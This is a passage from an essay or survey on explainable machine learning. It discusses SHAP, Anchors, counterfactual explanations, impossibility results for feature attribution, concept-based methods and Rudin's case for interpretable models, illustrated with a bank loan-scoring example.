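Computing Shapley values exactly is rarely practical. The number of sets $S$ doubles with each added feature, and a hundred features give more than $10^{30}$ sets, so software usually works from a random sample. Martens and colleagues warn that two runs on the same applicant and model, with different random numbers, can identify different features as "important".

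Software also needs a way to fill in features it treats as unknown. A common shortcut is to assume that features are independent and use values from other applicants, which can pair a student's income with an executive's mortgage. Lundberg and Lee's definition avoids such pairs by averaging only over applicants who share the known features, but it can give credit to features the model ignores. If people with secure jobs tend to earn more, learning that an applicant has a secure job can raise her expected score, so job security gets a share of the credit even when the model doesn't use it.

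### Anchors

LIME's inventors criticised it two years later in *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018). Their example is a model that judges whether a sentence is favourable. LIME's explanation of a sentence containing "not bad" gives "not" a positive score. A reader might conclude that the model generally treats "not" as praise, and so wrongly predict how it would judge "not good". The explanation is accurate for sentences similar to the first, but the reader has no way to know where it stops applying.

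An anchor is a rule that makes this limit explicit. For the sentence "This movie is not bad", the rule is that the model will almost certainly give a positive output if the sentence contains both "not" and "bad". Formally, a rule $A$ that holds for the input $x$ is an anchor if

$$\mathbb{E}_{D(z \mid A)}\big[\mathbf{1}_{f(x) = f(z)}\big] \geq \tau$$

$D(z \mid A)$ is a collection of altered copies of the input for which the rule still holds. The left side is the share of these copies that get the same output as the original. Ribeiro and colleagues set the threshold $\tau$ at 0.95. Their software starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, testing each candidate on fresh copies and keeping the ten most precise. Among the rules that pass the threshold, it returns the one that applies to the largest share of altered copies.

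They tried this on a model that predicts which loans on the website Lending Club will go bad. For one applicant the anchor was a credit score of 649 or less on the widely used American FICO scale. A loan officer can infer that the model will predict a bad loan for nearly all other applicants with scores that low, but not what it will predict for those with higher scores, for whom it also considers other facts. He can't conclude that a score of 650 would have changed the prediction, because the anchor is only a sufficient condition. The 5 per cent of cases that are exceptions may matter too, since they could all be people of one kind, such as the self-employed.

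Anchors work worst for borderline cases. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a man whom a model predicted, with a probability of only 0.57, to earn more than $50,000 a year. His anchor needed nine conditions, including his age, race, occupation and marital status, so it fits hardly anyone else. They concede that a LIME explanation may be better in such a case. An applicant who missed approval by $200 of income is also a borderline case, so she is likely to get a long and unhelpful rule.

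In their own study, 26 students predicted the outputs of several models and could answer "I don't know". After one explanation of the income model, students who saw an anchor made predictions for only 43 per cent of the cases, but all of those predictions were right. Students who saw a LIME explanation made predictions for 89 per cent of the cases, and 68 per cent of those predictions were right. The LIME group therefore made more correct predictions in all, but also many wrong ones. After a second explanation, the two groups were right about equally often when they made a prediction about this model. Clear limits mainly help people who would rather give no answer than a wrong one.

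### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter and colleagues think a person affected by a decision does not need an account of how the model works, even an approximate one. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 a year and explains that it would have offered the loan if the person had earned £45,000. Their definition of such an explanation requires every unmentioned variable to stay the same, and ideally the change should be as small as possible.

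To find one, a developer leaves the model $f$ as it is and searches for an altered input $x'$ that gives the desired output $y'$ and stays close to the real input $x$:

$$\underset{x'}{\operatorname{argmin}}\;\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x'), \qquad d(x, x') = \sum_{k} \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

In practice she raises $\lambda$, the weight on reaching the desired output, until the output is close enough to the desired one. $\text{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation of feature $k$, which measures how much the feature usually varies between people. Dividing each change by it puts features with different units on one scale. If incomes typically vary by 500 dollars and time in a job by four years, 200 dollars more income counts as a change of 0.4 and ten more years in the job as a change of 2.5. The search is therefore more likely to suggest the extra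 income. Adding up absolute differences also tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

The results depend heavily on the choice of distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam scores and race, then searched for what would have to change for each of five students to get an average prediction. With an ordinary squared distance and no rescaling, the search produced impossible earlier grades, including a negative one. With the distance above, it changed only the exam score for the three white students, but for the two black students it also changed their race to white.

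This shows that the network's predictions for those two students depended on race. The white students' explanations did not mention race, but that doesn't show that race had no effect on their predictions, which came from the same network. A counterfactual gives one set of changes that would have been enough to change the prediction, and other features may matter just as much.

A counterfactual is also a claim about a single altered input. If the applicant is told that an income of £45,000 would have been enough, she can't infer that another person with that income would get the loan. She can't even be sure that £50,000 would be enough for her, unless she knows that the score never falls as income rises. The altered input must also describe a case that could exist. Researchers use much the same search to fool image classifiers, and it often finds changes that are too small for people to see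 but still change the label. Wachter and colleagues thought counterfactuals would be unreliable for images until researchers found a way to exclude such results.

### Explanations for contesting a decision

Wachter and colleagues argue for this minimal kind of explanation because it can help a person understand a decision, contest it, or find out what to change before applying again. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to contest certain decisions a machine makes alone, and to have wrong data about them corrected. But as Wachter and colleagues read it at the time, it did not require the company to reveal which data the decision depended on. If the company holds tens of thousands of items about someone, she may have to check them all. A counterfactual that mentions income directs her to one item. If the bank has recorded her income wrongly, she has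 grounds to contest the refusal without knowing how the network works or why it uses income. The bank also discloses much less than it would by publishing the model.

The argument is convincing when the factual error is in the feature that the explanation mentions. But the search picks the smallest sufficient change, which may not involve the fact the bank got wrong. Suppose the bank's records include a debt that the applicant has already paid off, and that either removing it or adding 200 dollars to her income would have changed the decision. She receives the explanation about income, finds that the bank has her income right, and gives up. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several different counterfactuals, which would make this less likely, though the bank would still choose which ones to offer. A list of SHAP scores might help her more, because the debt would probably appear among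 the features that lowered her score. But Martens and colleagues cite a SHAP explanation given to a lay applicant as an example of an explanation too complex or unclear for its recipient.

She may also want to argue that the bank treats people like her unfairly. A counterfactual that changes her race or sex would be evidence that the model's output depended on that trait in her case. To show a wider pattern, she would also need to know how the model treats many other applicants, and Wachter and colleagues accept that counterfactuals do not provide such statistical evidence.

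Advice about the future is even less certain. If an applicant changes jobs to earn more, her time with her employer restarts from zero, which may lower her score, and the bank may have replaced the model by the time she reapplies. Wachter and colleagues note that a counterfactual can cover several changes at once. They also suggest that the bank could promise to approve her if she meets the stated terms within a set period.

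### What practitioners use now

Feature attribution remains the most common explanation method in practice, according to a small survey by Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*. They asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project that used an explanation method, and 70.6 per cent had used feature attribution. The respondents named 16 different feature attribution techniques. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer.

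Research has partly shifted away from feature attribution. Of 617 papers on explaining models at three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, 18 per cent dealt with feature attribution and 31 per cent with explanations based on concepts that a model has learned. Practitioners seem to choose methods largely for convenience. About 53 per cent of the respondents cited ease of implementation or good documentation as a reason for their choice, 47 per cent cited the method's popularity, and 29 per cent cited rigorous research behind it.

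## The criticism that explanations of single examples do not show general behaviour

The methods that practitioners use most explain one output at a time. The bank's developer and its loan officer mainly need to know what the model will do with applicants it has not scored yet, and critics doubt that explanations of past cases can tell them. The argument has three premises:

1. To use a system safely, people need to know how it will respond to new inputs.
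2. A local explanation describes the model's behaviour at one input, or close to it.
3. Nothing in the explanation indicates how far from that input the description holds.

It follows that a local explanation does not give people the knowledge that safe use requires.

The first premise fits the developer and the loan officer better than the refused applicant, who wants the reasons for one decision. The third premise is true of a list of LIME or SHAP scores but false of anchors, because an anchor is a rule that specifies which other inputs it covers.

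### Two models with the same local explanation

A small example shows how much can depend on the third premise. Take two models with one input:

$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } x \le 10 \\ 20 - x & \text{if } x > 10 \end{cases}$$

Near $x = 4$ both models return $x$. A method that samples only nearby inputs therefore fits both perfectly with the same straight line, which has a slope of 1. Someone who extends that line to $x = 14$ will expect 14. Model $f$ returns 14 there, but model $g$ returns 6.

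A more accurate explanation would not help, because this one is already completely faithful near 4, where the two models do not differ. Sampling more widely would reveal that the behaviour changes, but one straight line fitted to $g$ on both sides of 10 would describe neither side well. A bank's model could easily behave like $g$. It might raise an applicant's score for each of her first few credit cards and lower it for each one after that. An explanation for someone with two cards would not show that additional cards eventually lower the score.

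### The case for understanding the whole system

The philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, direct the criticism at the field's whole research strategy, which they call divide and conquer. Under this strategy, researchers develop many explanation methods, identify when people want explanations, and match methods to situations. Kästner and Crook grant that this often works. LIME has helped people judge which of two classifiers is better, and people can learn from counterfactuals what to change to get a different decision. But neither method shows how the parts of a trained network work together to produce its behaviour. Kästner and Crook call this the system's functional organisation, and argue that people need to understand it to anticipate what the system will do in untested situations.

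Kästner and Crook's main example is CLIP, an image model that learned to predict which text accompanied a picture on the internet. Researchers found in 2021 that they could fool it by sticking a paper label on an object. CLIP classified an apple labelled "phone" as a phone. According to Kästner and Crook, ordinary reliability testing would not have predicted this, and highlighting the label as the important part of the picture does not explain why CLIP relied on it. A systematic study of the network explained the error by identifying internal units that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Anyone who knows about these units can predict how labels will affect CLIP's output. Kästner and Crook ask the reader to imagine a similar weakness in an airport weapons scanner.

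They also deny that applying several methods independently would give people the same understanding. Each method picks up one kind of information, much as an EEG measures electrical potentials but can't show the brain's structure, and the results often remain unconnected. Replacing local explanations with global ones would not be enough either. A partial dependence plot is a global explanation that shows how a model's output changes on average with one feature, but it reveals very little about how the network works. They propose mechanistic interpretability instead, which tries to identify a network's internal components and what they do.

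The European Union's AI Act requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to understand the systems' capacities and limitations well enough to notice anomalies. Kästner and Crook think this takes general knowledge of the trained system. They argue that testing can't replace this knowledge because a system that takes in images has far more possible inputs than anyone could try.

The CLIP example is convincing for inputs that do not trigger the weakness. A local explanation of an ordinary photograph of an apple would highlight the apple, so nobody could have learned about the weakness from it. The example is less convincing once somebody has photographed an apple with a label on it. A local explanation of that photograph can suggest a general hypothesis, though somebody still has to test it. A developer who sees that the label decided the output can guess that other labels will work too,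 and can check by sticking a "piano" label on a chair. She would then know something general about CLIP without having looked at its internal units.

### What SHAP values reveal about a model

The two-model example applies to methods that sample only nearby inputs, but not to SHAP, which compares an output with the model's average over inputs that may be far away. If the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 20, model $f$ returns 10 on average and model $g$ returns 5. With only one feature, the SHAP value is the output minus the average, so at $x = 4$ it is $-6$ for $f$ and $-1$ for $g$. The explanations differ, but nobody could work out from $-1$ that $g$ turns downward at 10.

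The use of distant inputs causes trouble of its own. Consider a third model:

$$h(x) = \begin{cases} 10 - x & \text{if } x \le 10 \\ 3(x - 10) & \text{if } x > 10 \end{cases}$$

Its average is also 10. At $x = 5$ both $f$ and $h$ return 5, so both get a SHAP value of $-5$. But if $x$ rises from 5 to 6, the output of $f$ rises to 6 and the output of $h$ falls to 4. An applicant could not learn from the SHAP value whether a higher $x$ would help her. A line fitted near 5 would show this, since its slope is 1 for $f$ and $-1$ for $h$.

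Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that such pairs exist very generally. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output. It is linear if, when a model adds up one function of income, one function of debt and so on, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up the model's slopes along a straight path from a reference input to the input being explained.

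The theorem rests on two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary continuously around the input, and that some of the inputs used to compute the average lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. A single training example outside it is enough. The second is that the model comes from a class rich enough to allow any behaviour the user is considering inside the neighbourhood, together with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

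Now suppose a user sees only the attribution for one input and has to decide whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases nearby. Let specificity be the probability that she correctly answers "rises" when it rises, and sensitivity the probability that she correctly answers "falls" when it falls, each taken for the model on which she does worst. However she reads the attribution,

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

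A coin toss gives $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$, so she is not guaranteed to do better than chance. The proof works like the example of $f$ and $h$. Completeness makes the score depend on an average, and changing the model far from the input can move that average, and therefore the score, to any value without changing how the model behaves near the input.

People do draw the inferences the theorem rules out. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility criteria for cancer trials in which researchers took near-zero Shapley values to mean that a criterion had no effect on patients' survival. In general, a score of zero does not imply that the model ignores the feature, and a positive score does not imply that increasing the feature would raise the output.

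The theorem is about the worst case, so it does not show that SHAP is always useless. The models people train might be better behaved than the ones in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained networks on eight standard datasets, five of tables (including one on credit approval) and three of images. They used each method to judge whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients (the slope of the model at the input) sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did much better than chance on the images. So pessimism about answering these questions seems justified in practice too, at least for networks of this kind.

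The theorem does not rule out every way of learning how a model behaves. If the model is linear, any of these methods recovers its behaviour. If the user only asks about extremely small changes, the gradient gives the correct answer. The theorem also does not cover someone who compares attributions across many inputs, because it assumes that the user sees the attribution for only one. A developer can also run the model repeatedly instead of using attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for ten features of a sufficiently smooth model, roughly 20,000 runs would be enough to test whether a 5 per cent change in the features can move the output by more than 1 per cent. The test would detect such an effect with over 90 per cent probability and give no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this works for a watermark in the corner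 of an X-ray but not for the whole image.

### Showing people more than one example

Ribeiro and colleagues, who invented LIME, anticipated this criticism in 2016. They conceded that one explanation is not enough to judge a whole model, and proposed showing people a small set of explained examples that together represent the model. Their method for choosing the set is called submodular pick.

It starts by explaining a large number of inputs. Let $W_{ij}$ be the size of feature $j$'s score in the explanation of input $i$. The overall importance of a feature is

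$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}}$$

so a feature that helps to explain many inputs counts for more. If people have time for only $B$ examples, the software looks for the set of $B$ examples whose explanations cover as much importance as possible, counting each feature once however often it appears. Finding the best set would take too long, so the software adds one example at a time, always the one that adds the most. This is certain to reach at least 63 per cent of the best possible coverage.

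Ribeiro and colleagues tested this by asking online workers to choose between the classifier that had relied on words such as "Posting" and a second one trained without many of those words. The first looked better on the original collection, but on new websites about religion it was right only 57 per cent of the time, against 69 per cent for the second. The workers saw six explained messages for each classifier and had to say which classifier would do better in the real world. Most chose correctly, and they did much better when submodular pick had selected the messages than when the messages were selected at random.

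In a smaller test, 27 graduate students looked at ten pictures that a classifier had labelled as wolves or huskies. Ribeiro and colleagues had deliberately trained it on pictures in which every wolf stood in snow. Before the students saw any explanations, 12 mentioned snow as something the classifier might be using, and 10 trusted the classifier. Afterwards, 25 mentioned snow and only 3 trusted the classifier. The students inferred a correct general rule from a few local explanations, which the critics' argument might seem to rule out. But the rule was a single, visible one, and the classifier had mislabelled two of the ten pictures in ways that exposed it. The test also had no comparison group that looked at the pictures a second time without explanations.

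The weakness of submodular pick is that it selects examples to cover features, not the ways a model uses them. Models $f$ and $g$ have only one feature, so any single example covers it. A second adds no coverage, so the procedure does not favour showing one example from each side of 10.

Developers can also combine the scores from many inputs, but the result depends on how they do it. If they average the size of the local slope over all inputs between 0 and 20, they get 1 for both $f$ and $g$. If they keep the sign, they get 1 for $f$ and 0 for $g$, because the rising and falling halves of $g$ cancel out. If they plot the slope against $x$, they see the break at 10. Plotting SHAP values at every $x$ shows even more, because with one feature the plot reproduces the model's whole curve, shifted down by its average. Such plots answer the criticism well when features act separately. With a hundred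 interacting features, a plot for each one can again hide important behaviour, such as whether more income helps only people with few debts.

### Explaining with concepts

Another reply is to explain a whole class of outputs instead of a single one. TCAV, which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, measures how much a class depends on a concept that people already have, such as stripes. The user collects pictures with stripes and random pictures without them, and records how the network's internal units respond to each. A linear classifier finds the direction that leads from the responses to random pictures towards the responses to striped ones. For each picture of a zebra, the software checks whether a small step in that direction would raise the network's output for "zebra". The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which it would.

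This describes more than one example. If the concept were a larger $x$, the score over inputs from 0 to 20 would be 100 per cent for $f$ and 50 per cent for $g$. But a user couldn't tell from 50 per cent where $g$ changes direction, and a model that zigzagged could get the same score. The user must also think of the concept first, so nobody would have found the weakness in CLIP this way without suspecting that written words mattered.

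People can also misunderstand what a concept score means. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, imagine a network that classifies a cat as a carnivore, with the explanation that it detected the concept "whiskers". The picture shows a cat with whiskers, so a reader assumes that the network detected those. But the network may have mistaken blades of long grass in the background for whiskers, in which case the reader will be surprised by how it classifies a picture of grass without a cat.

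### How people fill the gaps

The whiskers case is part of a wider account of how people generalise from explanations. Jacovi and colleagues argue that people make sense of behaviour, including machines' behaviour, by asking what they would have had in mind in the same situation. When an explanation leaves something out, people fill the gap as they would for a person.

Suppose a model classifies the restaurant review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as positive, and a feature attribution highlights "Mexican". One reader may think the model treats nationalities as positive and expect the same result for "Best Indian I've ever had!" Another may think it treats types of food as positive and expect the same result for "Best fish I've ever had!" The highlighting supports both readings equally, and each reader may be quite confident in their own.

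This makes the third premise of the critics' argument more worrying. If people took an explanation to cover only one input, its failure to describe the model's behaviour on others would do little harm. But the loan officer who learns that a short time in her current job counted against an applicant will probably assume that the model is assessing job security, as he would. He may then expect it to make an exception for someone who has just moved to a permanent civil service post, although the model may contain nothing that corresponds to job security.

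Jacovi and colleagues did not test their conceptual analysis on readers, though they cite a study in which both computer science students and lay people attributed human-like thinking to AI systems. As a remedy, they propose letting people question the system about further examples until they find nothing that contradicts their mental model. They accept that this depends on how long people search. Someone who tried only inputs below 10 would never find one that contradicts the belief that $g$ always returns $x$.

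### Teaching people the patterns

If people generalise badly from single explanations, training them before they start work might help. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, tried this with fake hotel reviews. They used 800 genuine reviews of Chicago hotels and 800 by paid workers who had only imagined a stay. A simple linear model classified them with 86 per cent accuracy. It relied partly on the tendency of fake reviews to mention "Chicago", probably because someone who has never been to the hotel names the city instead of specific places.

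The 480 participants in the first experiment were paid online workers. Some read guidelines drawn from scientific papers, for example that genuine reviews contain more concrete detail about space. Others studied ten reviews, each shown with the model's prediction and its ten most important words highlighted. These reviews were chosen at random, by submodular pick, or by a procedure that repeated important words at intervals. Another group got both guidelines and examples, and a control group got no training. Everyone then judged 20 new reviews without help.

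After the tutorials, people were right about 60 per cent of the time, well short of the model. Only the guidelines and the random examples led to significantly better results than no training. Submodular pick did no better than random choice. This is disappointing after Ribeiro and colleagues' results, though choosing between two classifiers is a different task from learning what one of them has learned. *Argumentative Explanations for Pattern-Based Text Classifiers* (2022), which used a similar design with tests before and after the tutorial, reports that training and assistance with its explanations improved people's performance.

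The linear model gave each word the same weight in every review, so what participants learned about "Chicago" from one review was true of all the others, and the third premise hardly applied. They still learned little, which suggests that part of the difficulty lies in human memory and not in the explanations being local. In a separate study in which 16 students thought aloud, all 12 who saw selected examples were confused about why the software had highlighted particular words and made up their own reasons to help them remember, roughly as Jacovi and colleagues would expect.

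Lai and colleagues measured how well people spotted fake reviews, not how well they predicted the model's output. Their tutorials would probably have been poor training for predicting the output, because the model had classified all ten selected examples correctly. Participants therefore couldn't see where it went wrong. A bank that wanted to teach its loan officer about the scoring model would have to include some of the model's mistakes in the examples.

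### Whether a simplified explanation can still give understanding

The replies so far are attempts to make explanations cover more of a system's behaviour. The philosopher Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, instead defends explanations that simplify and leave things out. One objection is that LIME offers a mere rationalisation, since its linear formula works quite differently from the network and does not always match the network's outputs. Fleisher replies that the same is true of respected scientific models. The ideal gas law falsely treats molecules as if they did not interact, but a student who learns it still gains some understanding of gases.

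In his view, such a falsehood can help in three ways, and LIME's falsehoods help in all three. It makes the model simple enough to understand. It shows what makes no important difference, as when LIME greys out the irrelevant parts of a picture. It also directs attention to the pattern people care about. For example, LIME covers only small changes to the input, and a loan applicant is more likely to manage a small rise in income than a complete change in her finances.

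This answers the charge of rationalisation rather well, but it is a weaker answer to the criticism about generality. Physicists know when the ideal gas law is roughly right, which Fleisher gives as one reason it remains useful. Someone who has a LIME explanation of $g$ at $x = 4$ doesn't know that the explanation fails above 10. She understands why the model returned 4, but she is like a student who has learned the gas law and not when to stop using it. Fleisher notes that a feature LIME treats as unimportant may change the output if it changes enough. He also wants people to judge explanation methods as they judge scientific models, partly by their predictions, and he admits that many current uses may fall short. For example, LIME and SHAP can disagree about which features mattered most for the same output.

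### The opposite criticism

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam made nearly the opposite criticism in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). They thought explanation methods could describe broadly how a medical system behaves, but were too unreliable for a doctor to use in a decision about one patient.

A method that explains one case at a time can still be more accurate about general behaviour than about a single case, and averaging is one way this can happen. Suppose that SHAP software, which works from random samples, typically gets an applicant's score for income wrong by 10 points in either direction. If the errors are independent, the average over 100 applicants will be wrong by only about 1 point. The developer can then say with some confidence how much income contributes on average, although an individual applicant's explanation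 may be badly wrong. Averaging does not remove errors that go in the same direction for everyone, such as the credit that SHAP can give to a feature the model ignores.

The two criticisms are compatible, and which one matters more depends on the person. The loan officer can't tell which other cases an accurate explanation applies to. The applicant doesn't need hers to apply to other cases, but she does need it to be right about her own. A counterfactual explanation serves her better than a list of scores because it is easy to check.

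Ghassemi and colleagues recommended rigorous validation of medical systems as a more direct way to make them safe. Kästner and Crook would reply that nobody can test every input, and that testers don't think of things like a label on an apple. This is a fair objection to relying on tests alone, but reading an explanation of one patient's scan does not prepare a doctor any better for unexpected inputs.

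## How explanation methods relate to interpretability

The bank could avoid many of these difficulties by replacing its network with a model short enough for the loan officer to read. If it keeps the network and adds SHAP scores, the scores might make the network interpretable or might only give people something to read alongside it. Researchers disagree about which is true, partly because they mean different things by "interpretable".

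### Transparency and post-hoc interpretation

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers called their models interpretable without defining the word. He thought people ask for interpretability when they care about something that an accuracy score does not measure. In one example, a model trained on hospital records predicted that pneumonia patients were less likely to die if they also had asthma. This was true of the records, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have given them less care, and the model's accuracy on the old records did not reveal this problem.

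Lipton separates transparency, which means understanding how a model works, from post-hoc interpretation, which means getting other useful information out of it. A LIME explanation is a post-hoc interpretation, and so is a list of similar past cases. Transparency can concern the whole model, its parts or its training:

- A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time.
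- It is decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning.
- It is algorithmically transparent if people understand the training procedure well enough to prove, for example, that it will settle on a single solution.

Even a decomposable model with easily read weights can mislead. Lipton points out that in a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on the other features. Suppose that 80 of 100 old people and 20 of 100 young people have had the vaccine. Among the old, 20 per cent of the vaccinated and 30 per cent of the unvaccinated catch flu. Among the young, the figures are 5 and 10 per cent. In total, 17 of the 100 vaccinated people and 14 of the 100 unvaccinated people catch flu. A linear model that includes only vaccination therefore gives it a weight of +3 percentage points, while one that also includes age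 gives it a weight of −7.5. The first weight could persuade someone that the vaccine causes flu.

People have none of these forms of transparency. A doctor can justify a diagnosis by describing similar patients, but nobody can trace the calculation in her brain. If that justification makes her interpretable, "interpretable" can't also mean "transparent". Lipton concludes that anyone who calls a model interpretable should state which definition they are using.

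Researchers still use the terms inconsistently. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) adopts Lipton's three levels of transparency but defines algorithmic transparency as openness of the calculation from input to output. A network would then seem to count as algorithmically transparent if the bank published its parameters. Afroogh and colleagues distinguish attempts to make a model's decisions understandable to users, which they call explanation, from attempts to find out how the model really works, which they call interpretation. But they define mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, as an explanation attempt.

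### Two trees and a network

Suppose the bank considers replacing its network with a small decision tree that the loan officer can apply by hand. He first checks whether the applicant earns at least $3,000 a month. If she does, he accepts her unless she has missed a payment in the past year. If she earns less, he accepts her only if she has no debts.

In Lipton's terms, the tree is simulatable and decomposable, but the network is neither. Adding SHAP scores doesn't change that, because they are a post-hoc interpretation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, would also still call the network with SHAP scores a black box, but for a different reason. She usually calls a model interpretable if its designers have constrained its form to make it useful to someone or to respect known facts about the domain, for example that a score should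 never fall as income rises.

Hase and Bansal do not distinguish between interpretability and explainability. They call a model interpretable if people can predict its outputs, and they treat explanation methods as tools that may make a model more interpretable. Under this definition, an experiment is needed to find out whether SHAP scores make the bank's network interpretable.

The verdicts differ more for a larger tree. If the loan officer answers 12 yes/no questions about each applicant, and every answer leads to a different next question, the whole tree contains 4,095 questions.

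| Question | Small tree | Large tree | Network with SHAP scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a person work out one decision by hand? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can a person take in the whole model at once? | Yes | No | No |
| Has someone constrained its form so that people can follow it? | Yes | Arguably | No |
| Can people predict its outputs without consulting it? | Almost certainly | Doubtful | Only a test can tell |

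Lipton noted that a large decision tree can pass one version of simulatability and fail another. He adds that a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network, since a person could work through a network with two inputs and one internal unit on paper. Hase and Bansal use "simulatable" to mean only that people can predict a model's outputs. An experienced loan officer might predict the network's outputs well without being able to do any of its arithmetic. Experiments with people, such as those of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, are needed to establish whether short models are easier to predict.

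The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that researchers should stop looking for a definition of interpretability. According to *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020), she holds that the search leads people to see greater transparency as the only solution to the problems that opaque models cause. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) lists three such problems that she identified. Someone who can't follow a model's reasoning may have no justification for accepting its output, may fail to notice discrimination, and may have no rational way to settle a disagreement with it. The bank can partly address these problems without calling either model interpretable. It can justify relying on a model by its record on past loans, and look for discrimination by comparing the refusal rates of men and women with similar finances.

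Erasmus and colleagues find the argument compelling but still want a definition. In their view, every network is already explainable, because a complete list of its weights and calculations explains any output, however long the list is. They define interpretation as moving from one explanation to another that people understand better. Boge and Mosig, in *Put it to the Test*, call the first part of this account very sketchy and say it does not match actual XAI methods. SHAP fits the account awkwardly, because software such as Kernel SHAP runs the model on altered inputs and never reads the list of weights it is supposed to interpret.

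### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin wants people who make high-stakes decisions to stop explaining black boxes and use interpretable models instead. She argues, as Afroogh and colleagues later did, that a completely faithful explanation would leave no need for the black box. She adds that if a simple model agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, so people can't trust any of them. That conclusion goes a little too far, since a bank can run both models on an applicant's data and check whether they agree.

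But Rudin's argument is much stronger when two models agree on an output for different reasons. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of its scores that depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, so a model that uses race can reproduce many of the scores even if COMPAS uses only those two. She would call such a model a summary of predictions, not an explanation.

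Other explanations are accurate but leave out too much. A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that most influence a network's output. Rudin shows one picture of a dog for which the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. The maps show which part of the picture mattered but not what the network did with it.

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for tables of meaningful features, although developers usually defend black boxes as more accurate. When she helped to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results let the team find problems in the data, and correcting these improved performance significantly.

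COMPAS requires more than 130 facts about each defendant. A program called CORELS produced a model that was about equally accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for anyone who meets one of these conditions:

- He is male and aged 18 to 20.
- The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
- The person has more than three prior offences.

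CORELS searches for the list of rules that makes this total as small as possible:

$$\text{share of training cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.01, a list of three rules that gets 20 per cent of cases wrong scores $0.20 + 0.03 = 0.23$. A list of ten rules that gets 16 per cent wrong scores $0.16 + 0.10 = 0.26$, so the shorter list has the better score. Trying every possible list could take longer than the universe will last. CORELS uses theorems to rule out most of them, and it solved the Florida problem in under a minute.

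Short models also leave less room for clerical mistakes. Rudin considers a case in which 1 per cent of form entries are wrong. If the errors are independent, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error, compared with 3 per cent of forms with three.

COMPAS is less useful as evidence about complicated models. As Rudin says, experts designed it without machine learning, and its documentation suggests that it would be interpretable if the company published it. The comparison shows that a secret tool had no advantage over a public one, but it doesn't test a deep network against simple rules.

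*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) gives a more general reason to expect that simple models can compete. Many models often fit the same data about equally well, which researchers call the Rashomon effect. The more such models there are, the more likely one of them is simple. This is especially plausible when outcomes are noisy, because chance then limits how accurate any model can be. Loan repayment seems noisy, so Rudin's advice probably suits the bank. Lipton reports that FICO, whose credit scores many American lenders use, chose logistic regression, a fairly simple method, partly for its interpretability.

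Applicants who understand a model may game it. Lipton notes that people can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits, although this makes them no better able to repay. Rudin thinks a model that can be gamed is usually badly designed, because people should be able to raise a credit score only by becoming more creditworthy. She suggests governments could ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs as well. A weaker rule would require anyone who introduces a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable models on the same task.

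Her advice is hardest to follow for large language models. The rule lists she describes work on tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or income. She thinks designers can also build some interpretability into image models, for example by having them compare a picture with known cases. But a language model takes in raw text and has to handle tasks that nobody listed in advance. People who need its abilities can't switch to an interpretable model unless one exists that is about as capable.

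### When no simple model will do

Hatherley and colleagues defend post-hoc explanations as one useful tool among several. They accept that these explanations only approximate what a black box does. But human experts' explanations often don't match the process that led to their judgments either, and doctors rely on them anyway. In their view, an explanation can be valuable if it gives a doctor functional understanding, such as the ability to predict how the output would change with the patient's data. They cite experiments in which explanations helped, though the wider evidence is disputed. They also recommend telling doctors how the developers designed and tested the system, and what its known weaknesses are.

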